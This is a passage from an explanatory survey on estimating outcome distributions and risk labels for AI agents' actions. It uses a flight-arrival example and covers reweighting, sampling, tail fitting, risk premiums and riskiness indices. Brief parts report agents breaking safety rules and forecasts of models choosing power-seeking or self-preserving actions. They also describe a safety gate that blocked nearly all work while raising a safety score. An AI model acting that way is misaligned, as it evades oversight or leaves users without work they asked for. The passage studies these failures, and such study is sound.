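| Warning | 4 | 900 | 9 | 1% |

In the records, people who arrived two hours ahead missed 32 of 1,000 flights, or 3.2%. But if everyone had arrived two hours ahead, they would have missed 2% of flights on half the mornings and 14% on the other half, an average of 8%. Using 3.2% by mistake would change the decision, because it would give arriving two hours ahead an expected value of $940.80, higher than the $928 for arriving three hours ahead.

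To correct this, the developer weights each record by 1 divided by the probability that a traveller in those circumstances took that action. A two-hour arrival on a clear morning counts as 1 ÷ 0.9 trips, and one on a morning with a warning counts as 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. The weighted number of missed flights is 18 ÷ 0.9 + 14 ÷ 0.1 = 20 + 140 = 160, or 8% of 2,000 trips. For four-hour arrivals, the same calculation gives 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 missed flights, or 0.5%. This method, called inverse propensity scoring, goes back to the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson in 1952.

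Reweighting works only if the records include the action in all the circumstances where the agent might take it, a condition that *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) states formally. If nobody had ever arrived two hours ahead after a warning, there would be no records to reweight. The records must also contain whatever influenced the choice. If travellers saw the traffic warnings but the developer's records omit them, the bias remains, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains for the general case. Large weights also make the estimate noisy. One more missed flight among the 100 two-hour arrivals on warning mornings would raise the estimate from 8% to 8.5%.

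*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) notes that most such methods estimate only the average outcome, which isn't enough for a label that depends on bad outcomes. Huang and colleagues extend reweighting to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes. For every amount *t*, they add up the weights of the records with a result of *t* or worse and divide by the total number of records.

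They prove that the error in several risk measures computed this way shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √*n*, where *n* is the number of records. Their proof covers the tail average, which is the mean of the worst results, but not a plain quantile, because a small change in an estimated probability can make a quantile jump. In the flight example, the 5% quantile for a two-hour arrival is $360 if the estimated chance of missing the flight is 5.1%, but $960 if it is 4.9%.

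Developers can add to the bias by discarding failed runs as useless data. *MLE-World* (2026), which trains a model to predict a machine-learning program's output without running it, keeps failed runs in the training data. A predictor trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, which are the ones developers most need to be warned about.

### Simulated, imagined and forecast outcomes

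A simulation can estimate the results of actions that nobody has taken. For the flight, a program could draw random times for bag drop, security and the walk to the gate, add them up, and repeat this thousands of times. Its estimates of rare outcomes depend heavily on whether it accounts for delays that tend to happen together. Suppose a traveller misses her flight only when bag drop and security both have serious delays, and each has one on 5% of days. If the delays are independent, she misses 0.25% of flights. If they always happen together because a holiday rush causes both, she misses 5%. Each queue is delayed equally often in both cases, so checking the queues separately wouldn't reveal that the program had wrongly treated them as independent.

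Software agents can sometimes try an action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system they work on. This shows the action's immediate effect in one situation, but not its later consequences. When Zhao and colleagues tested an agent's proposed actions in a sandbox before allowing them, the agent still broke safety rules later in some tasks.

Where no simulator exists, a language model can generate a plausible outcome. In ToolEmu, a set of 144 test tasks for agents, one language model generates the response to each tool call, and a second reads the whole session and scores its safety from 0 to 3. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested 27 models on these tasks this way. The method is cheap and puts no real patient or bank account at risk. However, the language model may not generate bad outcomes as often as they really happen, so a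 developer can't find the probability of a bad outcome just by generating 100 outcomes and counting the bad ones.

Some researchers train models specifically to predict how a computer system or other environment will respond to an action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that such training raised the accuracy of an agent's explicit predictions from 69.9% to 78.3% on a set of command-line tasks. More than one in five predictions were still wrong, which is a high error rate for someone looking for outcomes that happen once in 20 or once in 200 tries.

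Zhao and colleagues directly tested seven models' forecasts of risk. Each model read the history of a recorded task, the agent's next action and the available safety rules or guidance. It then predicted whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The forecasts looked up to six actions ahead in digital office tasks and up to three in simulated household tasks.

Accuracy, like raw agreement between labellers, can be high simply because most actions are harmless, so a model with high accuracy could still miss many of the risky ones. Several models caught a much smaller share of the risky actions after the first step, even where their accuracy hardly changed. Part of this drop may come from the test's design. The later labels describe what the recorded agent did next, so a model had to guess the agent's future choices as well as their consequences.

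The same researchers then used the forecasts to block actions. On the digital tasks, a safety score out of 100 rose by between 2.7 and 10.1 points for all four agents they tested, though the agents processed about six times as much text on average. These gains are weak evidence that the forecasts were good, because reversing the forecasts also raised the score. In another experiment, the researchers reversed every forecast for one agent, so that the gate blocked the actions the model had classified as safe and allowed the ones it had classified as risky. The safety score rose further, from 85.1 to 90.1, because the agent got almost nothing done and so had few chances to break a rule. Its score for completing tasks fell from 82.4 to 13.7.

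People can forecast outcomes too. If an expert says that 95% of travellers get from the airport entrance to the gate within 140 minutes, then arriving 140 minutes before the gate closes leaves a 5% chance of missing the flight. The much smaller chances for arriving four or six hours ahead can't be worked out from that estimate alone, and few people have seen enough flights to judge them. Forecasts by people are most useful where records can't exist. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of neurological prognosis, uses experts' guesses for patients when nobody could observe what would have happened under a different decision. It assesses these patients separately from those with known outcomes, because the guesses may be wrong.

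### How many trials a rare outcome needs

Data on rare outcomes is scarce whatever the source. Suppose an action fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this must be no more than 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

A traveller who arrives four hours ahead has a 0.5% chance of missing her flight, so *n* is at least −2.9957 ÷ −0.0050125 = 597.7, which rounds up to 598 trips. If she arrives six hours ahead, the chance is 0.05% and the formula gives 5,990 trips. As a rule of thumb, *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*. Someone who flies twice a month would take about 25 years to make 598 trips and about 250 years to make 5,990.

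Estimating a failure rate takes many more trials than seeing one failure. At a rate of 0.5%, 598 trips contain three missed flights on average, but one or five would not be unusual. The random variation in a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, so reducing the typical error to a fifth of the rate takes about 25 missed flights, or 5,000 trips. The trials also have to be independent, because 598 passengers held up by the same motorway closure give the developer information about only one closure.

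Similar reasoning gives the number of draws needed for at least a 95% chance that the worst result is at or below the 5% quantile. Each draw has at least a 5% chance of landing there, so the chance that *n* draws all land above the quantile is at most 0.95ⁿ. This bound is 5.1% for 58 draws and 4.8% for 59, so 59 draws are enough.

The worst draw may be far below the 5% quantile. For the three-hour arrival, the true 5% quantile is $940, because the traveller misses only 2% of flights. But a sample of 59 trips has a 70% chance of including at least one missed flight, which makes the worst draw $340. A developer who used the worst draw to estimate the quantile would usually be $600 too pessimistic.

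Tests of language models show how much a small sample can miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when sampled 10,000 times per request.

A developer can run fewer trials by oversampling the rare cases and then weighting the results by how often those cases occur, much as with the biased records. Suppose serious disruption occurs on 1% of mornings, and a traveller who arrives four hours early misses the flight only then. If the developer simulates 200 disrupted mornings and the traveller misses 100 flights, the estimate is 50% × 1% = 0.5%. Random sampling would need about 20,000 mornings to include that many disrupted ones. With a more elaborate version,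 Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The developer needs to know the 1% figure, however, because doubling it would double the flight estimate.

### Fitting a model to the tail

A developer can also fit a curve to the worst results in the data and extend it to results worse than any recorded. This requires a graded measure, such as how long a traveller needed to reach the gate. That time shows how close she came to missing her flight, whereas a record of "caught" or "missed" doesn't distinguish a traveller who had an hour to spare from one who ran to the gate. The same measurements can be used for all five arrival times, provided that arriving earlier doesn't change how long she needs.

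In the running example, 8% of travellers need more than two hours and 2% need more than three, so the extra hour divides the chance by four. If each further hour does the same, 0.5% need more than four hours and 0.03% need more than six. The four-hour figure is exactly right, but the six-hour figure is too low, since the true chance is 0.05%. The developer could get these estimates from about a thousand trips instead of several thousand, but small errors in the sample grow as the developer extends the curve. If 2.5% of the sampled travellers had needed more than three hours, the same calculation would have given 0.08% for six hours.

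*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a more flexible method called peaks over threshold. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution to only the results beyond a high threshold. This family of curves can represent tails that thin out quickly or slowly. The developer no longer has to assume that the chance falls by the same factor with each hour, but has to estimate the curve's shape from the same few extreme results.

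Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a straight-line model to forecast failures of AI models. For each prompt in a sample, they measured the probability that a model would give a harmful answer. They put these probabilities on a transformed scale, fitted a line to the ten highest, and extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. In forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation but too imprecise for some labels, because the risks of arriving four hours ahead and six hours ahead differ by only a factor of ten.

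They also forecast how likely a model was to pick a power-seeking or self-preserving action in multiple-choice questions, as they varied the instructions describing its role. The average error in the probability was 0.05, but it was 0.14 on questions where no instruction in the sample had raised the probability above one half. Developers most need a forecast in these cases.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) state that this method assumes that the tail stays close to the straight line as far out as the forecast reaches, and that the sample includes the kinds of case that produce the worst results. They built one test to break the second assumption. An agent crossed a grid towards a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. A sample of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including none of the layouts with many traps, in which case the forecast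 describes only the easy ones.

The method also failed on real data. When Schwarzer and Niekum used real users' prompts that had been flagged as toxic, the forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven language models. Jones and colleagues had underestimated the worst case only 34% of the time, but a single AI model wrote their prompts from a fixed instruction, and real prompts are probably more varied. A better curve wouldn't have been enough, because common cases may contain almost no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrained the agent until its failures followed the line more closely, which cut the squared forecast error on the grid by a factor of 14.

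### Learning labels without a distribution

The developer can also train a model to produce labels from examples, without estimating the distribution of outcomes. *AutoSpec* (2026) learns safety rules from recorded agent sessions labelled safe or unsafe. Plaut used the 0-to-3 safety scores from 3,888 ToolEmu sessions to train agents directly on pairs of sessions on the same task whose scores differed by at least two points. The agents became much safer by the same kind of scoring, and they kept 84% of the gain after later training to be more helpful. Direct learning is practical when nobody can put a number on how bad the outcomes would be, or when a new action has no record of its own but resembles actions people have already labelled.

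Records of past incidents leave out the times when nothing went wrong. An incident log for the 2,000 trips above would list 32 missed flights after two-hour arrivals and 9 after four-hour arrivals. A model that learned from the log would treat two hours as about three and a half times as risky as four, when it is sixteen times as risky. The developer couldn't correct this by reweighting the log, because it doesn't show how often people chose each arrival time. A model that learns from labelled examples instead will learn the labellers' mistakes.

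A learned label also merges likelihood with severity. On the ToolEmu scale, a session scores 1 if it carries either a likely but mild risk or a possible but severe one. A cautious user might accept only the first, but the score doesn't distinguish them.

Like hard-coded labels, learned ones don't fit a traveller with different stakes. Someone who has the outcome distributions can raise the cost of a missed flight from $600 to $6,000 and recalculate. The three-hour arrival then drops to $820 on average, and the four-hour arrival becomes the best choice at $890. But someone who has only the labels needs new examples from travellers with similar stakes. Asking labellers to record likelihood and severity separately would preserve some of the information in the distributions, though they would have to make one more judgement per example.

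## Ranking actions by relative risk premium

Once a developer has an outcome distribution for every action, they can turn each distribution into a single score. One of the scores that Clatterbuck and colleagues suggested is the relative risk premium. Suppose a coin toss pays $50 on tails and $150 on heads. It pays $100 on average, but a cautious person might find a sure $87 just as good. That $87 is her certainty equivalent for the toss. The $13 difference between this and the $100 average is her risk premium. Dividing the risk premium by the average gives her relative risk premium, 13%.

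To calculate these amounts, the developer needs a utility function *u*, which gives the value of each sum of money to the evaluator. Let *X* be the uncertain result, *CE* its certainty equivalent, and E the expected value:

*u*(*CE*) = E[*u*(*X*)]

risk premium = E[*X*] − *CE*

relative risk premium = (E[*X*] − *CE*) ÷ E[*X*]

If every extra dollar is worth the same to the evaluator, the premium is zero. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps, so the certainty equivalent is below the average and the premium is positive. An evaluator who likes risk has a negative premium.

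### From measuring people to ranking actions

Economists mostly use certainty equivalents to compare people. They offer everyone the same gambles, so differences in the answers come from the people. To rank actions, a developer instead has to use the same evaluator for every action. If Nate scored one arrival time and Kate scored the next, nobody could tell whether the second was riskier or Kate was just more cautious.

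The best-known way to measure people's risk aversion is a list of choices. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave 212 people at three American universities ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, both lotteries had a 10% chance of paying their higher prize. That chance rose by ten percentage points with each choice, reaching 100% in the last, when everyone should have taken the $3.85.

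Someone who cares only about the average takes the safer lottery four times and then switches. A later switch shows more caution. Holt and Laury converted the number of safe choices into a range for *r*, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, in this utility function:

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*), or the logarithm of *x* when *r* = 1

An *r* of 0 means risk neutrality, and higher values mean more caution. A person who makes six safe choices has an *r* between 0.41 and 0.68. Someone who makes nine or ten falls in the class that Holt and Laury named "stay in bed", with an *r* above 1.37.

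At the original prizes, about two thirds of people made more than four safe choices. The range of 56–81% that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite comes from prizes 20 times as large, with 56% for hypothetical money and 81% for cash. People therefore looked bolder with hypothetical money than they were with real money.

This result also conflicts with the utility function, because with a constant *r*, multiplying every prize by 20 should leave every choice unchanged. Holt and Laury got a better fit from a function in which relative risk aversion rises with the size of the prizes.

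L'Haridon, Abdellaoui and Driouchi (2011), in *Risk aversion elicitation*, varied the money in the list instead of the odds, with each choice between a lottery and a sure sum. This locates the certainty equivalent directly. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, in *Measuring risk aversion with lists*, always used a coin toss for €15 or €5 as the lottery, and raised the sure sum in ten steps from €5 to €15. A sure €8.30 was preferred to the toss by 29% of people, and a sure €9.45 by 73%, so many people's certainty equivalents were between those sums. This means a relative risk premium of between 5.5% and 17%.

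Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre also tested whether the other pairs in a list affect a choice. When they removed the three best pairs from Holt and Laury's list, the share of people who chose the safer option in the seventh pair fell from 34% to 18%, although that pair had not changed. Removing pairs from the list with sure sums had no significant effect.

An estimate of someone's risk aversion can depend more on how it is measured than on the choice of utility function. Zhou and Hey (2017), in *Context matters*, measured the risk aversion of 96 people in four ways, with dozens of questions for each, and fitted four models of preference to the answers. The estimates varied more between the ways of asking than between the models.

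A developer therefore can't look up a person's true *r* and put it into the formula. Ranking actions is easier, because the evaluator can be an openly stated convention and doesn't have to match any particular user. The ranking is still useful if reasonable changes to the convention don't reorder the actions.

### The flight with a fixed evaluator

Suppose the evaluator has a constant *r* of 2. This makes the evaluator more cautious than nearly everyone in Holt and Laury's experiment, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The utility function becomes −1 ÷ *x*, so the certainty equivalent is the harmonic mean of the results, which is 1 divided by the average of 1 ÷ *x*.

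For the three-hour arrival, with its 98% chance of $940 and 2% chance of $340, this gives:

*CE* = 1 ÷ (0.98 ÷ 940 + 0.02 ÷ 340) = $907.96

The average is $928, so the risk premium is $20.04 and the relative risk premium is 2.2%. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Hours ahead | Expected value | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium | Relative risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800 | $665.00 | $135.00 | 16.9% |
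| 2 | $912 | $847.06 | $64.94 | 7.1% |
| 3 | $928 | $907.96 | $20.04 | 2.2% |
| 4 | $917 | $911.45 | $5.55 | 0.6% |
| 6 | $879.70 | $879.06 | $0.64 | 0.07% |

The premium is lower for each earlier arrival, as it should be. Unlike hand-written levels, premiums also show how much the risk differs between actions. Going from two hours to one adds almost ten percentage points, while going from six hours to four adds about half a point.

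Six hours is the safest arrival time, but this evaluator prefers four hours, which has the highest certainty equivalent. The relative risk premium measures only how much the uncertainty lowers an action's value to her, while the certainty equivalent also counts the $40 she would lose by waiting two more hours. An agent that always took the action with the lowest premium would make its user wait at the airport longer than she prefers.

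Choosing the action with the lowest premium can lead to a worse mistake. Suppose one action pays a sure $100 and another pays $100 or $200 at even odds. The second action never pays less than the first, but its relative risk premium is 11.1%, because its average payoff is $150 and its certainty equivalent is $133.33. The sure $100 has a premium of 0%, so an agent restricted to the safest label would turn down a free chance at another $100. Before applying the labels, the developer should remove any action that another one matches or beats in every case.

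A shortcut based on the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, works badly here. *Discrete Arrow–Pratt indexes for risk and uncertainty* (Baillon and L'Haridon, 2021) recounts John Pratt's 1964 result that the premium for a very small risk is approximately half its variance times the evaluator's absolute risk aversion. For this evaluator, the relative risk premium is then about the variance divided by the square of the average. For the three-hour arrival this gives 7,056 ÷ 928², or 0.8%, compared with the true 2.2%. The estimate is too low because the approximation only suits small risks, and a $600 loss is large for someone whose trip is worth $1,000, even though its 2% probability keeps the variance small.

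The developer also has to decide whether to count the traveller's wealth beyond the trip itself. The table is calculated as if she had none. If she had $10,000 in savings and the same *r* of 2, her premium for the three-hour arrival would fall from $20.04 to about $0.68, and she would prefer three hours to four.

### When evaluators disagree

Changing the evaluator can change the order of the actions. Gamble A pays 50 or 150 with equal probability. Gamble B pays 10 with 5% probability and 104.74 otherwise. Both average 100.

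| Evaluator | Premium for A | Premium for B | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1 | 13.4% | 6.9% | A |
| *r* = 2 | 25.0% | 28.9% | B |

The more cautious evaluator gives more weight to B's rare result of 10. Neither evaluator is wrong, so a developer who labels one gamble as riskier is agreeing with one evaluator over the other.

The flight has the same problem, though only for a very cautious evaluator:

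| Hours ahead | Premium at *r* = 1 | Premium at *r* = 2 | Premium at *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 16.9% | 45.7% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 7.1% | 47.7% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.2% | 43.4% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 37.2% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 0.07% | 26.5% |

At an *r* of 10, arriving two hours ahead scores as riskier than arriving one hour ahead. The traveller is much less likely to miss the flight if she arrives two hours ahead, but if she does miss it, she ends up with $360 instead of $380 because she has lost an extra hour. As *r* grows without limit, the evaluator considers only the worst result. The premiums then rise from 52.5% for one hour to 68.2% for six, the reverse of the sensible order.

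For some pairs of gambles, the order doesn't depend on the choice of evaluator. A mean-preserving spread replaces one of a gamble's results with a further gamble that has the same average as that result. For example, a sure 100 might become 50 or 150 at even odds. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1970 that every risk-averse evaluator who follows expected utility theory dislikes such a change. They also showed the converse, that if two gambles have the same average and all these evaluators prefer the first, a series of mean-preserving spreads can turn the first into the second. The preferred gamble then has second-order stochastic dominance over the other.

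A developer can test for this by calculating each gamble's average shortfall from a target, counting results above the target as zero. If two gambles have the same average and one has a smaller or equal shortfall at every target, all risk-averse evaluators will agree that it is less risky. A and B fail the test because A has the smaller shortfall at a target of 50 (0, against 0.05 × 40 = 2 for B), while B has the smaller shortfall at a target of 100 (0.05 × 90 = 4.5, against 0.5 × 50 = 25 for A).

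The arrival times have different averages, so the developer first divides each result by the average for its arrival time. This doesn't change the relative risk premium of an evaluator with a constant *r*. The worst result is then 47.5% of the average for one hour, 39.5% for two, and lower for each earlier arrival. An earlier arrival has a smaller shortfall at a target of 100% but a larger one at low targets, so none of the ten pairs passes the test.

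If all evaluators had to agree, the developer would have no ranking, even though every moderately cautious evaluator orders the five times the same way. It seems more practical to compute the premiums at several values of *r* that real users might have, and send an action to a person for review if its rank differs between those values.

### Indices that need no chosen evaluator

Some economists have tried to define a gamble's riskiness without choosing an evaluator. *An Economic Index of Riskiness* (Aumann and Serrano, 2008) considers only people with constant absolute risk aversion, whose decision about a gamble doesn't depend on how rich they are. It finds the one who would be indifferent between taking the gamble and refusing it, and defines the gamble's riskiness as 1 divided by that person's absolute risk aversion. The gamble is therefore riskier when the indifferent person is less risk-averse.

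For a gamble whose gains and losses are *g*, the index is the positive number *R* that solves

E[*e*^(−*g* ÷ *R*)] = 1

Two axioms determine the index, apart from the choice of unit. The duality axiom concerns two people, one of whom is more averse to risk than the other at every level of wealth. If the more averse person accepts the riskier of two gambles, the less averse person must accept the less risky one. The homogeneity axiom requires that doubling every gain and loss doubles the riskiness.

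Aumann and Serrano also require that a gamble never count as riskier than one it is sure to outperform. Their index meets this condition, but many familiar measures don't. Aumann and Serrano compare a gamble that pays 1 with a probability of 98% and loses 1 otherwise with an improved version that pays 2 instead of 1 in half of its wins. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives 0.29 for the original and 0.42 for the improved version, so this measure rates the improved version as riskier. The relative risk premium has the same flaw, as the example of the sure $100 showed.

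Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart proposed a different index in 2009, based on avoiding bankruptcy. It is the number *R* that solves

E[log(1 + *g* ÷ *R*)] = 0

Suppose a coin toss wins $120 or loses $100. At even odds the formula requires that

(1 + 120 ÷ *R*) × (1 − 100 ÷ *R*) = 1

Multiplying this out gives 20 ÷ *R* = 12,000 ÷ *R*², so *R* is $600. Someone with $600 would end up with $720 if she won, a gain of 20%, or $500 if she lost, a loss of one-sixth. A 20% gain followed by a one-sixth loss would return her to $600. Foster and Hart proved that a person who can't borrow, and who refuses every gamble whose index is above her current wealth, will never go bankrupt. The Aumann–Serrano index for this toss is nearly the same, about $602.

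The Aumann–Serrano and Foster–Hart indices can disagree widely when a large loss is rare. Aumann and Serrano discuss a driver who declines to pay $100 for insurance against a 0.1% chance of losing $20,000. Compared with buying the insurance, the driver gains $100 with a probability of 99.9% and loses $19,900 otherwise. A 2006 draft of their paper gives an Aumann–Serrano index of about $2,750 for this gamble, but solving the draft's formula gives about $7,490. The Foster–Hart index is about $20,040. A coin toss that wins $1,800 or loses $1,500 scores about $9,020 on the Aumann–Serrano index and $9,000 on the Foster–Hart index. Going without insurance is therefore less risky than the toss by the Aumann–Serrano index but more than twice as risky by the Foster–Hart index.

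Both indices require some chance of a loss and a positive average. All the results of the flight are gains compared with not travelling, so the developer needs another starting point. Suppose the traveller could take a train instead, and that trip is worth a sure $700 to her:

| Hours ahead | Gain if she catches the flight | Loss if she misses it | Chance of missing it | Aumann–Serrano | Foster–Hart |
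|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $280 | $320 | 30% | $424 | $492 |
| 2 | $260 | $340 | 8% | $144 | $340 |
| 3 | $240 | $360 | 2% | $94 | $360 |
| 4 | $220 | $380 | 0.5% | $72 | $380 |
| 6 | $180 | $420 | 0.05% | $56 | $420 |

The Aumann–Serrano index gives the sensible order. The Foster–Hart index is higher for a six-hour wait than for a two-hour one, because it can't be lower than the largest possible loss, however unlikely that loss is. That limit suits someone who wants a guarantee against bankruptcy, but it would be a strange reason to label the longer wait riskier.

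Neither index changes if the gamble becomes less likely to happen. If an agent's action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting the toss for $120 or −$100 and otherwise does nothing, both indices rate it as risky as the toss itself. Aumann and Serrano defend this on the grounds that anyone who follows expected utility theory would accept both or refuse both. But a user who sees a label before approving an action probably expects the label to reflect how likely the action is to go wrong.

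Schreiber (2013), in *Economic Indices of Absolute and Relative Riskiness*, adapts the Aumann–Serrano approach to returns, the ratio of what an investment pays to what it cost. Schreiber keeps the duality axiom but applies it to relative risk aversion. In place of homogeneity, squaring every return must double the riskiness, much as if the investor earned the same return twice in a row. For a return *X*, the index solves

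E[*X*^(−1 ÷ *R*)] = 1

Suppose an investment either doubles a person's money or loses a third of it, with equal probability. With *R* = 1, the average is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 3/2 = 1, so the index is 1. An investor with a constant *r* of 2 would be indifferent between putting all her wealth into it and not investing.

Schreiber's index assumes that an investor puts all her wealth into the investment, and the order of two investments can change if she puts in a smaller share. One investment can also be riskier than another by Schreiber's index but less risky by Aumann and Serrano's. A developer who avoids choosing an evaluator therefore still has to choose an index, and the order of the actions can depend on that choice too.

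If the train were worth $950, every arrival time would have a negative average compared with taking the train. Schreiber suggests treating the absolute riskiness as infinite in such cases, so all five times would tie. *A General Index of Inherent Risk* (Schnytzer and Westreich, 2012) extends the Aumann–Serrano approach to gambles with negative averages and applies it to roulette, horse betting and share options.

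### Dividing by the average or by the spread

Mikaelson and colleagues object to dividing the premium by the expected value, at least when comparing AI models. Each of their gambles has two equally likely results, so the standard deviation is half the difference between them. The certainty equivalent can't be below the lower result, so the premium can't be more than one standard deviation. A gamble that pays 85 or 115 can therefore have a relative risk premium of at most 15%, while one that pays 0 or 200 can reach 100%. A relative premium of 15% would show extreme caution about the first gamble but only mild caution about the second.

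To compare a model's caution across gambles with different spreads, they measure how far the certainty equivalent is from the lower result *L* to the higher result *H*:

*u* = (*CE* − *L*) ÷ (*H* − *L*) = 0.5 − risk premium ÷ (2 × standard deviation)

Here *u* is a position between the two results, not a utility. A neutral model scores 0.5, and one that accepts the lowest possible sum scores 0. The researchers chose this measure partly because it doesn't require fitting a utility function, and earlier studies had not found a single stable one that suits language models.

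Their argument for dividing by the spread is about measuring the evaluator. It doesn't carry over to ranking actions, where the evaluator is fixed and a small spread is a good reason for a low score. For an evaluator who considers only the worst result, the premium is exactly one standard deviation both for a gamble that pays 99 or 101 and for one that pays 50 or 150, so dividing by the spread rates them as equally risky. Dividing by the average gives 1% and 50%, which is far more useful to someone choosing between them.

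Mikaelson and colleagues also limit their claims to gambles with two equally likely results. With other odds, the premium can be much larger than the standard deviation. For the three-hour arrival, the standard deviation is $84, but the evaluator who considers only the worst result has a premium of $928 − $340 = $588, seven times as large.

In their experiment with rising stakes, every gamble paid half or one and a half times its average, like Gamble A. The relative spread was therefore always the same, so they did divide by the average. Between the lowest and highest stakes, Claude Sonnet 5's premium rose from about 10% to 24%, equivalent to *r* rising from about 0.75 to almost 2. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from about 5% to 15%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from neutral to about 8%. A constant *r* describes these models no better than it describes Holt and Laury's participants. Two smaller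 models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral throughout.

The tendency of newer models to stay close to neutral is part of a trend. In six of the seven model families compared, the newer model chose the option with the higher average more often. The older models could usually work out the average too, but details of the scenario more often led them to choose the other option.

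If a developer had a language model supply the certainty equivalents, a model that simply computes averages would return $800 for the one-hour arrival and $928 for the three-hour one. Every premium would then be zero, and all five arrival times would get the same label. Setting the evaluator with a formula avoids this and keeps the labels from changing when the developer replaces the model.

### When the average is near or below zero

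The relative risk premium fails for actions that roughly break even. Suppose the evaluator has $1,000 in savings and an *r* of 2, and considers three coin tosses that each lose $100 on tails. The calculation has to include her savings because this utility function doesn't work for negative sums.

| Win on heads | Expected value | Risk premium | Relative risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | $5.00 | $10.97 | 219% |
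| $101 | $0.50 | $10.10 | 2,019% |
| $99 | −$0.50 | $9.91 | −1,981% |

The tosses and their dollar premiums are nearly identical, but dividing each premium by the toss's average makes the $101 toss look nine times as risky as the $110 toss. The $99 toss has the lowest score, so an agent that sorted the tosses by score would label the worst one as the safest.

Many of an agent's actions, such as paying a bill, cancelling a subscription or deleting a file, have averages near or below zero, at least if the developer counts only the direct costs. Shifting the starting point can make the averages positive, but any large enough shift would do this, and the choice of shift affects every score.

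The developer can instead rank actions by the premium in dollars, or by the premium divided by a fixed amount such as the user's monthly budget. Both give the same order, which for the flight is also the order by relative risk premium. Divided by a monthly budget of $1,000, the premiums for the three tosses would be about 1% each. With either measure, larger transactions will tend to score higher than smaller ones with the same relative risk, which is probably what a user with a fixed budget would want.

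## Ranking and choosing actions by their worst outcomes

The other score that Clatterbuck and colleagues suggested measures bad results directly, for instance by basing a decision on the worst 5% of outcomes. This can mean two procedures, which give different answers for the flight.

In one procedure, the developer fixes the tail level, the percentage that determines which quantile to use, and scores every action at that level. At 5%, the scores are:

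| Hours ahead | Chance of missing the flight | 5% quantile | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $380 | 4th |
| 2 | 8% | $360 | 5th |
| 3 | 2% | $940 | 1st |
| 4 | 0.5% | $920 | 2nd |
| 6 | 0.05% | $880 | 3rd |

If the traveller arrives one or two hours ahead, she misses the flight more than 5% of the time, so the 5% quantile is a missed flight. For the other three arrival times, it is a caught flight, and the one with the shortest wait scores best. Arriving two hours ahead ranks last because a traveller who misses the flight has wasted $20 more of her time than if she had arrived one hour ahead. The score doesn't reflect that she is almost four times as likely to miss the flight if she arrives one hour ahead instead of two.

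In the other procedure, the developer varies the tail level and records which action has the highest quantile at each one. An action's label is then the tail level at which an agent would choose it:

| Tail level | Arrival time chosen | Range of levels with the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | Above 30% |
| 10% | 2 hours | Above 8%, up to 30% |
| 5% | 3 hours | Above 2%, up to 8% |
| 1% | 4 hours | Above 0.5%, up to 2% |
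| 0.1% | 6 hours | Above 0.05%, up to 0.5% |

This puts the arrival times in the sensible order. At each of these tail levels, the agent chooses the shortest wait that keeps the chance of missing the flight below that level. Five tail levels could therefore serve as the five risk profiles, one for each class of user.

At the 5% level, the most cautious that Clatterbuck and colleagues give, the middle action ranks highest here. A developer who wanted the most cautious users to arrive six hours ahead would need a level of 0.5% or lower. The right level depends on how rare the bad outcomes are, so levels that suit flights may not suit payments or deletions.

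Labelling by tail level also has odd effects. At a level of 0.05% or lower, the quantile outcome for every arrival time is a missed flight, so the agent minimises waiting and arrives one hour ahead. The labels also depend on which other actions are available. Without the three-hour option, an agent using the 5% level would arrive four hours ahead.

Some actions get no label. Suppose an agent can take a sure $100, a gamble that pays $50 or $150 at even odds, or a gamble that pays $90 with 60% probability and $140 otherwise. The sure $100 has the highest quantile at every level up to 50%, and the even-odds gamble has the highest at every level above 50%. The third option doesn't have the highest quantile at any tail level, so it gets no label, although its average of $110 is the highest of the three.

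### Choosing by a quantile

The economist Charles Manski wanted to know whether a reasonable theory of choice could use only the order of the outcomes and not the distances between them. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, proposed that an agent might maximise a fixed quantile of utility. In symbols, the agent prefers *X* to *Y* when

*Q*τ[*u*(*X*)] > *Q*τ[*u*(*Y*)]

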